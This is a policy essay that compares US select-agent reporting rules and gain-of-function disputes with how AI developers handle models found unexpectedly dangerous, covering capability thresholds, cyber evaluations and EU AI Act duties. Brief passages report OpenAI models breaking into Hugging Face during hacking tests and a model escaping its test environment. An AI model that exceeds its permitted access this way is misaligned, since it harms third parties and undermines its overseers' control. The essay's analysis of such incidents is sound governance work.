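# Pathogen identification rules and the gain-of-function disputes as precedents for AI models that prove unexpectedly dangerous

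## The problem of unexpected danger in AI models and in laboratories

Pathogen identification rules tell a laboratory what it must do when it finds a dangerous microbe in a sample. In the United States, they are part of the regulations on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on an official list. Separate policy covers gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger property. Much of that policy grew out of a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over experiments that made a bird flu virus pass between mammals. Writers on AI policy have looked to both fields for precedents because AI developers also encounter dangers they did not plan. A developer may learn only after building a model that it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

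### How a model comes to have abilities nobody planned

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on a very large body of data, that people can adapt to many uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), training usually begins by having the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next guess slightly better. After many repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. As its predictions improve, the model picks up abilities that no engineer programmed, such as debugging software or explaining a chemical reaction.

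Developers can forecast a model's overall error rate fairly well, because it falls smoothly as they add data, computing power and parameters (the model's weights). Particular skills improve less smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues point to modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, which all improved quite suddenly in several language models as the models grew. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, and some attribute them to how the tests are scored. Even if scoring explains the jumps, a developer planning the next model cannot work out which skills it will have from a good forecast of its error rate.

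So testers can measure a model's abilities only once they have a partly trained copy or the finished model. Even then, the measurement is incomplete, because nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform. Its abilities can also grow after release, when customers train it further on specialised data or connect it to a search engine. Sometimes a better instruction is enough, as when users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

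A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in safety work it mostly concerns dangerous fields such as biology or cyberattack. Many evaluations are sets of exam questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers and found that publicly described question sets were the most common biology tests, and that models had quickly come to score near the top of all of them, even those written to capture practical laboratory skill. These scores are hard to relate to the real risk because question sets leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

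Evaluations matter because they help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra precautions. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

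Lines of this sort have proved hard to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that some models clearly approached a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Slower studies in real laboratories gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic wrote this while explaining why it was restructuring its policy, so it had some reason to emphasize the difficulty, but Epoch AI's review of the tests supports a similar conclusion.

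### Select agents and the programme that regulates them

The select agent regulations mostly use a list of named organisms and toxins instead of a threshold. An organism or toxin is listed if it could pose a severe threat to the health of people, animals or plants. The list has 63 entries, according to a fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) (2025), including the agents of anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. Two agencies run the programme and review the list at least every two years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten humans, the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those that threaten animals and plants, and the two share responsibility for some agents.

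Only registered laboratories may hold a select agent, unless an exemption applies. There were 230 registered entities in 2024, and academic institutions were the largest group. The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page records 196 inspections that year. Anyone who will work with the agents must first pass an FBI background check.

The programme grew out of a 1995 case in which the authorities arrested a microbiologist who had bought three vials of the plague bacterium by mail order after misrepresenting why he wanted them. He was a former member of the Aryan Nations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history, and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress was troubled by how easily a person could obtain such organisms legally, and in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 it told the health department to list them and regulate their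 transfer. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) treats this as the first attempt to regulate biological agents by list. The rules covered transfers, however, so they had little effect on a laboratory that kept a dangerous culture in its own freezer and never sent it anywhere.

That changed after October 2001, when someone mailed four letters containing anthrax; 22 people fell ill and five died. The USA PATRIOT Act of the same year specified who may not have access to select agents. A further Act, signed on 12 June 2002, extended registration beyond transfer to possession and use, according to the Department of Energy's notice *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002). FSAP took its present form in 2003 and gained a "Tier 1" category, for the agents most open to deliberate misuse, in 2012.

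Both rounds of legislation were responses to a crime, and in both cases the danger was that the wrong person had a familiar organism. The law contains little about organisms that do not exist yet.

### Gain-of-function research and dual-use research of concern

Taken literally, the term "gain-of-function research" covers a great deal of ordinary biology. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language explainer of June 2026 gives the example of yeast engineered to produce insulin, and notes that only a small share of the work is highly dangerous. The disputes concern that small share, which consists of experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, easier to catch or able to infect new hosts. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, complains that their defenders credit dangerous gain-of-function research with the benefits of the harmless kind. Federal funding now depends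 on this distinction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research until the government had a new policy, and that the policy of July 2026 barred federal support for the types of DGOF research it defines.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is defined by what other people could do with the results, whereas gain-of-function research is defined by what an experiment does to an organism. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) defines dual-use research as work meant to yield information that can protect public health or national security but that could cause harm if misused. The words "of concern" narrow this to life-science research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. DURC and gain-of-function research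 often overlap. In the bird flu dispute, people worried both that the new strains would be released accidentally and that the papers would serve as instructions. The US government issued its DURC policy in March 2012, during that dispute.

A virus and a paper about it are separate objects, so a government can lock up the virus while it debates the paper. Model weights don't allow this separation because they are both information and the working part of the model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

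### Finding a hazard, making one, and making one by surprise

Comparisons between AI and biology tend to run together three situations that biological policy treats differently.

A laboratory may find a known hazard, as when a hospital laboratory tests a patient's sample and identifies the plague bacterium. The laboratory did not create the danger, and scientists have already named and described it. In such cases, FSAP's identification rule requires the laboratory to report the agent, secure it, and transfer or destroy it.

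Researchers may also make a new hazard on purpose. They cannot be sure the experiment will work, but they know which property they are after, so someone else can judge the proposal before they start. The DURC policy, the 2017 P3CO review framework and the DGOF policy of July 2026 all address this kind of work. These policies apply through federal funding, whereas the select agent rules bind anyone who holds a listed agent, whoever funds the work. Those rules overlap with the three policies in one respect, because they forbid a few kinds of experiment on select agents without prior government approval.

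An experiment with a different or more modest aim may yield a pathogen more dangerous than anyone predicted. A list of dangerous pathogens is of limited use here because the new organism may not be on it. Advance review can miss it too. The P3CO framework, for example, applied only to proposed work that was *expected* to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The relevant precedent is the stop-and-notify rule, which requires researchers to halt and tell their funder or regulator once a result passes a stated limit.

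AI has its own version of each situation. A team that trains a narrow model to design poisonous molecules is creating a hazard on purpose. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such models from their definition of frontier AI, arguing that the harms are intended or at least foreseeable and that more targeted rules would suit these models better. An outside researcher who discovers that somebody else's published model can plan a cyberattack is in a position more like the hospital laboratory's.

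A virologist who creates an unexpected hazard may have had no intention of strengthening the virus. An AI developer whose new model exceeds its own forecast has also created an unexpected hazard, but it set out to build a more capable model and had every reason to suppose that some dangerous abilities would come with the useful ones. It could not foresee which abilities would emerge, how strong they would be, or how soon they would appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) even includes risks that are "difficult to fully anticipate" in its description of frontier AI. Because developers can expect some danger, they have a weaker claim that they could not have prepared, and a rule written for rare laboratory accidents might apply to them quite often.

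### Who has drawn the comparison

People in more than one camp have taken up the idea of learning from laboratories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Koessler and Schuett's review of risk assessment methods in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and of how far AI developers could use them. Those who have looked at FSAP in particular have mostly been interested in its licence.

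Anderljung and colleagues, two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposed in 2023 that governments might license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development too. Most regulators wait for a product to reach the market, but they cite two American exceptions, the rules for experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which registers and inspects laboratories during research. They argue that AI also needs early regulation because models can be stolen before release and because companies often use new models internally first. They also warn that licensing the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk.

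The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, followed this up in December 2023 with *Catching bugs*, a study of FSAP itself. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) interviewed three former CDC officials and examined four features of the programme: its coverage of research, its use of in-house inspectors, its handling of uncertain risks and its failure to anticipate new ones. They thought well of the licence but less well of the reliance on a list. *AI Model Registries* (2024) used the programme's national database of who holds which agents as a precedent for a government register of AI models.

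In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels, the codes of practice for laboratories at four grades of precaution, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, where those abilities were still too unreliable to be of much use or provided nothing that a search engine would not. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later, and accepted that it might have to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities.

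Anthropic's AI Safety Levels resemble biosafety levels less than the names suggest. A laboratory generally chooses a biosafety level for an organism it already knows something about, while Anthropic had to test each new model to learn which level it needed. Biosafety also mainly concerns accidents, whereas the ASL-3 measures dealt chiefly with theft of the weights and misuse by customers. In a laboratory, such measures would count as biosecurity, although GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that many precautions serve both purposes. Anthropic said in 2023 that biosafety levels were relatively stable and that its own would need rapid revision. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By February 2026 the higher levels were still largely undefined, and Anthropic restructured its safety policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry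 should do.

In a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, the former New York City politician Joe Borelli likened AI companies to virologists pushing ahead without restraint and described recent incidents as AI's own "lab leaks". His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI models whose hacking ability the company was testing. He wanted companies to have a legal duty to report such incidents, rather than a ban like the one on funding DGOF research. The analogy mixes two events. A model that gets out of its test environment resembles a release from a laboratory, which FSAP handles under a separate reporting rule. Discovering that the model has the ability is closer to identifying a pathogen.

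Developers most need to know their obligations when they discover that a model is unexpectedly dangerous, and a licence or a register does not by itself supply them. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessment and update their safeguards when they learn significant new information about a released model, which provides a trigger and a response. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Information for Clinical/Diagnostic Laboratories, Healthcare Facilities, and Other Entities Not Registered* also specifies who is responsible and sets a deadline in days. Any rule for an unexpected danger, biological or digital, has to specify what triggers the duty, who must act, by when, and what they must do.

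## AI models that proved more capable than expected

A duty that begins when a model turns out more dangerous than expected depends on whose expectation counts. That expectation could be the developer's forecast, the median answer of a panel of experts, or a trend line extrapolated from earlier models. These can differ, since a developer who has watched test scores climb throughout training may expect a result that no outside forecaster predicted.

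Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported adding safeguards or restricting access for at least three models because of proven or suspected dangerous abilities. The problem was therefore fairly common at these two companies, but the three models did not all exceed expectations in the same sense.

### Claude Opus 4, a danger the developer anticipated

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its forecast for the model was about right. The forecast concerned a threshold for AI models, the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far enough below this threshold to need only the baseline safeguards. But it had improved on some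 of the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic expected a model in the near future to approach or cross the threshold. The company decided to put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established by then that the model needed them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come near the threshold. So Anthropic could not have used even a good forecast for the whole generation to determine which models needed the extra protection.

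Anthropic launched Opus 4 without knowing whether it had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. The company's policy at the time required those safeguards for a model that had reached the threshold and also, as Anthropic explained, for one not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic called its decision to apply them precautionary, although the policy seems to have required it. The company continued testing and said that it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

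### Claude Mythos Preview and abilities that nobody trained for

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, comes closer to an unexpected danger, though there was some warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records early signs in training that it would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems.

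*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. That figure makes the skill look broader than it was, because almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

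Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to verify this account. Even if it is accurate, an ability that emerged without explicit training could still have been foreseen, since Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements that help a model patch a flaw also help it exploit one. The size of the jump in a single generation would have been much harder to predict.

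Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with the trend in general ability across its earlier models. It adapted an Epoch AI index that rates test difficulty and model ability on one scale and gives each model a single score. Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of its recent ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pace of progress had not changed. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. Anthropic treats this result cautiously because the error bars were wide and few tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It attributes the faster progress to particular advances by its human researchers, but concedes that it cannot publish most of the evidence for this.

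Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally. The company says its scaling policy did not require this restriction. Its threshold assessments covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not the ability that most worried Anthropic. Thresholds written in advance can miss a new danger for much the same reason that a list of known organisms can.

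### How far forecasts missed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, provides a forecast from outside the AI developers. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI tracks how quickly it doubles among the best models.

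In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure with the institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026 AISI had revised the estimate internally to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024. This revision roughly doubles the yearly growth factor. A length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 2.8 when *d* is eight and about 5.9 when *d* is 4.7.

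AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the two trends. AISI cannot measure the gap precisely, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It also does not know whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. The original trend is based on few models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

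AISI's results changed again when it tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved at a later stage of the model's development. This version completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a developer keeps training a model after testing it, the results may therefore be out of date by the time the model is released.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses about fifteen cyber tests to estimate how far new models exceeded expectations. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI is much more confident that models improved at exploiting flaws than that they improved at finding them. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but Anthropic's partner programme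 included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Expert panels have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This finding concerns experts' views of the field as a whole and does not show that they would have misjudged any particular model.

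General ability has improved much more steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its overall index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, and progress in 2026 stayed close to that line. Epoch AI estimates that the larger change came earlier, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who had adjusted to the faster pace therefore had little reason to be surprised by the overall index in 2026. The trend in software engineering is similar. AISI calculates from measurements by METR, a research non-profit, that the length of software task that models can complete doubled every 4.2 months before Mythos Preview, and every 4 months with that model included. But one extra model has a limited effect on a fitted line, so this is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was unremarkable at software.

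The index's steady rise is compatible with AISI's cyber results, because an average over many tests can rise smoothly while some skills improve suddenly and others stop improving. It is also compatible with the faster progress Anthropic measured, since Epoch AI plots the best models from any company and Anthropic plotted only its own.

### GPT-6 Astra and the difference between "crossed" and "cannot rule out"

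OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber ability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

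OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, having already planned as though each new model could reach that level. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, the next threshold, in a forthcoming model called Astra, which it later named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days.

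OpenAI's announcements include no earlier forecast of Astra's cyber ability, so they do not show how far the model exceeded expectations. The best evidence is that OpenAI had to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which suggests that OpenAI got the result before its safeguards were ready. This evidence is imperfect because the break-in at Hugging Face in July had already given OpenAI a reason to tighten its security.

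On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave Astra the first Critical rating of any model. By then the company had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

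These announcements rest on different evidence. A developer that says a model has crossed a threshold is claiming positive evidence that it has the ability, while "cannot rule out" means only that the tests have failed to show that the ability is absent. The model may be close to the threshold, or the tests may be too easy or too noisy to tell. Anthropic observed with Opus 4 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

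Nearly a year after Opus 4, Anthropic faced much the same question about Mythos Preview and biological or chemical weapons. It found it "hard to be confident" either way and applied strong safeguards anyway. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model had exceeded the best human performance on every task Anthropic once used to rule this ability out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with it.

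The choice between these standards determines when a duty would begin. A rule triggered when a crossing cannot be ruled out would have applied to Astra 25 days sooner than one triggered by a confirmed crossing. It would also have applied to Opus 4 at launch, while a rule requiring confirmation might never have applied to that model.

Acting on suspicion will produce false alarms, and they are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running monitored models. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical, it extended this monitoring to every use of the model with tools, such as code execution. Acting on suspicion can also weaken the incentive to find out whether the suspicion is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that once it has adequate safeguards,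 it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Developers made different release decisions after confirming what their models could do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold and said in the same announcement that it planned to make the model available soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. It judged that its safeguards were sufficient to do so.

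## Identifying a regulated pathogen and reporting it

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to those test results largely under policies they had written themselves. A hospital laboratory that identifies the plague bacterium has much less discretion. It must report the identification immediately. Within seven days, it must also submit a form and either destroy the bacterium or transfer it to a laboratory that is allowed to hold it.

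Three sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) contain these duties. The first, 42 CFR 73.5, covers agents that threaten human health and that CDC regulates alone. The other two, 42 CFR 73.6 and 9 CFR 121.6, are the health and agriculture departments' versions of the rule for "overlap" agents such as anthrax, which threaten both people and animals.

### An exemption with conditions

The three sections are exemptions from a licensing system, and reporting is one of the conditions for exemption. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's continuously updated online text of the health department's rules, describes the licence, which is called a certificate of registration. To get one, a laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. The government may inspect the laboratory or ask for its security, biosafety and incident response plans. The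 certificate covers one physical location and lasts at most three years.

All these requirements would make little sense for a laboratory that learns what is in a sample only by testing it. The exemption lets such a laboratory stay outside the licensing system as long as it reports the agent, secures it and disposes of it on time. A laboratory that misses one of these conditions loses the exemption and then possesses a select agent without registration. According to CDC's January 2024 proposed rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, unregistered possession can bring civil, criminal or administrative penalties. The laboratory therefore has a strong reason to report the agent.

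The exemption is open to "clinical or diagnostic laboratories and other entities", but it covers only an agent in a specimen presented for diagnosis, verification (checking that a diagnostic procedure performs as well as it should) or proficiency testing. A specimen is a sample from a person, an animal, a plant or the environment, or a culture grown from such a sample. The diagnosis must relate directly to protecting human, animal or plant health.

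These definitions don't cover a researcher whose experiment produces a dangerous strain, or one who finds an old vial in a freezer. This limits the comparison with AI, because a developer testing its own new model is more like the first researcher than like a diagnostic laboratory.

### The first report and Form 4

Under the rules in force on 18 August 2026, a laboratory that identifies a select agent must report it to CDC or APHIS by telephone, fax or email. It must also notify whoever provided the specimen and any other authority that federal, state or local law requires. It must submit Form 4, which records what it identified and what became of the agent, within seven calendar days of the identification. It must keep a copy of the form for three years.

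The laboratory must make the first report "immediately" for certain named agents. In 73.5, these include the plague bacterium, the smallpox and Ebola viruses and botulinum toxin. Section 73.6 adds the bacteria that cause anthrax, glanders and melioidosis. The regulation sets no separate deadline for the call or email about any other agent, but Form 4 has to follow that first report, so the laboratory has at most a week to make it.

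Copies of the regulation differ on this point because the rule changed in 2017. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), only identifying a named agent required a call, fax or email, and Form 4 was enough for the rest. The 2017 amendment extended this requirement to every identification and added the notice to the specimen provider. It left the older paragraphs about named agents in place, so the current text contains a general duty to report followed by a stricter one for some agents. According to a footnote in FindLaw's copy, part of the amendment "was without effect", which may explain the overlap.

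The Agriculture Department's version, eCFR's *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins*, has the same seven-day deadlines and the same notice to the specimen provider, but it does not name any agents for faster reporting or use the word "immediately". The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance for unregistered laboratories follows the stricter version, with instructions to report anthrax and the other two overlap bacteria at once.

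None of these texts defines "immediately" for a laboratory, but the same regulations give federal law enforcement agencies 24 hours to report that they have seized one of the named agents.

The lists of named agents have also fallen out of date. Among the agents that CDC regulates, they match the high-risk Tier 1 category except that they omit Nipah virus. CDC proposed adding Nipah to Tier 1 because it can spread between people and kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those who fall ill, and the change took effect in January 2025. In August 2026 Nipah was still missing from the immediate-report list in 73.6, and the Federal Select Agent Program guidance leaves it out of both its table of agents to report immediately and its table of other reportable agents. A laboratory that identifies Nipah must still report it, because the virus is a select agent. But the text requires a faster report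 for tularaemia, a bacterial disease, than for Nipah, which looks like an oversight. An AI law that set different deadlines for different dangerous abilities would need the same regular updates.

Notifying the specimen provider matters because a hospital that sent a sample may still have the rest of it, or a culture grown from it, and its staff may have handled both without special precautions. An outside tester of an AI model would similarly have to tell the developer as well as the government, since the developer holds the weights and controls who can use them.

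The deadline is longer for proficiency tests, in which a laboratory receives a sample to check whether it can identify the contents correctly. The laboratory has 90 calendar days from the day the sample arrives to submit Form 4 and to transfer or destroy the agent, so it cannot postpone the deadline by delaying the test. For a diagnostic specimen, the seven days begin only when somebody identifies the agent. The longer period makes sense if the sender already knows what the sample contains, because the result is then no sign of an outbreak.

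The health department may accept less stringent reporting in "extraordinary circumstances, such as a widespread outbreak". The Agriculture Department's section has no such clause, but in an emergency both departments may grant a 30-day exemption and extend it once by another 30 days. According to Federal Select Agent Program guidance, highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses are currently exempt from the Agriculture Department's animal-agent rules.

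During an outbreak, the government learns less from each additional report while the paperwork grows. Something similar could happen in AI if several developers passed the same threshold within a few months. The first report that a model can attack well-defended computer systems would be important news, but by the tenth, the government would probably need to know how that model differed from the others.

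### What counts as an identification

Most of these deadlines start when the agent is identified, but the regulation does not define identification. It defines diagnosis as analysis for the purpose of "identifying or confirming" the presence of a select agent. This wording suggests that identifying an agent and confirming it are separate steps, but the regulation does not specify whether the seven days can begin before the agent is confirmed.

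In the United States, one laboratory often screens a sample for dangerous organisms and another confirms the identification. Sentinel laboratories, many of them in hospitals, usually see a sample first. They belong to the Laboratory Response Network, a national network for detecting biological threats. They rule out the dangerous organisms or, if they can't, refer the sample to a reference laboratory, often one run by a state health department. The identification is at most presumptive until the reference laboratory confirms it.

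If a presumptive result started the deadline, the government would hear about real cases sooner, but it would also receive reports about harmless relatives of the listed organisms. A hospital could hold a dangerous culture for several days before any of these federal deadlines began if they started only after confirmation.

An AI law would also have to specify whether the reporting deadline starts at suspicion or at confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra, those dates were 25 days apart. AI also has no established counterpart to the reference laboratory. OpenAI both raised the suspicion about Astra and announced the confirmation. If the deadline started at confirmation, a developer could therefore influence when its own deadline began.

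The select agent rules handle doubt more firmly in a few places. They exclude most subtypes of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and clade II, one of the two main branches of monkeypox virus. A laboratory can rely on these exclusions only if it "can identify that the agent is within the exclusion category". If it knows it has monkeypox virus but can't determine the clade, it has to treat the virus as regulated. Anthropic's policy treated Claude Opus 4 similarly.

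### Weakened strains that become dangerous again

The health department can also exclude a particular weakened strain of a select agent, or a toxin modified to be less potent. A laboratory applies in writing with scientific evidence, and the department must determine that the strain or toxin does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The exclusion takes effect when the department notifies the applicant, and the programme lists it on a public website.

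A strain loses its exclusion if someone subjects it to "any manipulation that restores or enhances its virulence", meaning its ability to cause disease. It then becomes a select agent again, and whoever holds it needs a registration that covers it. Because this provision depends on the experiment's outcome, whatever the researcher intended, it is one of the few parts of the select agent rules that cover a hazard created unexpectedly.

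The provision still has gaps as a precedent for unexpected dangers. It protects only against the return of a danger already on the list, and it gives the researcher no grace period. A hospital can hold an agent from a diagnostic specimen for up to seven days, but a researcher whose excluded strain regains its virulence cannot use that exemption, because the strain did not arrive as a diagnostic specimen.

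The idea would carry over fairly well to an AI model that had tested below a threshold. A regulator could treat that result as valid only for the model as tested and require a new assessment if someone trained it further or connected it to new tools. If the weights were public, whoever strengthened the model would be responsible, just as a laboratory that strengthens an excluded strain needs the registration. However, a rule that covered only modifications would miss gains from better instructions, so it would have to refer to the ability itself.

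### Select agents found by accident

Laboratories also find select agents that they did not know they had. In its January 2024 proposal, CDC counted at least 100 such reports since 2003 from organisations that were not registered to possess what they found. Many of the samples belonged to studies by people who had since left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for them. Some were labelled with obsolete names for the pathogen. Others came from laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the regulations existed.

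CDC proposed to call such an event a "discovery" and to require anyone who made one to report it immediately, whether or not they were registered for other agents. A new Form 6 would record the circumstances. But in its final rule that December, again titled *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the agency adopted only the changes to the list of agents and left the reporting duty for a second rule. The regulations still did not contain that duty in August 2026.

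The proposal is not yet final. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, describes a notice of 8 September 2026 that invites comments on Form 6 until 9 November. Laboratories had been reporting discoveries on Form 3, which CDC designed for thefts, losses and releases. With Form 6 and other revisions, CDC expects the programme's paperwork to take 8,919 hours a year, an increase of 5,416 hours, part of which corrects earlier underestimates.

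A laboratory that discovers an agent in its freezer is in a worse legal position than a hospital that identifies one in a patient's sample. The hospital meets a condition of its exemption by reporting. The laboratory has usually already broken the rules by possessing the agent, and its report is evidence of that. CDC wants Form 6 partly to assess violations. Some laboratories may have kept quiet about what they found or destroyed it, and the count of 100 would not include them.

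### What AI laws require a developer to report

Most AI notification laws require a report after an incident, like the select agent programme's rule on thefts, losses and releases. The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception.

Article 52 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to notify the European Commission when the model meets the Act's condition for posing systemic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The provider must do this without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

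This last phrase means that notification may come very early. A developer plans its computing budget before starting a large training run, so it can often predict that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission then learns that another very large model is coming, but not what it can do. Article 52 does not require a second notice if a test later shows that the model can plan a cyberattack.

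The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing particular abilities. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. For the most advanced models, signatories define risk tiers, based largely on capabilities, and evaluate their models against them. Around the time of each model's release, they send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. That report should show whether the model has reached a higher tier, but its deadline depends on the release date, not the test date. Deadlines for reporting incidents under the Code range from two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

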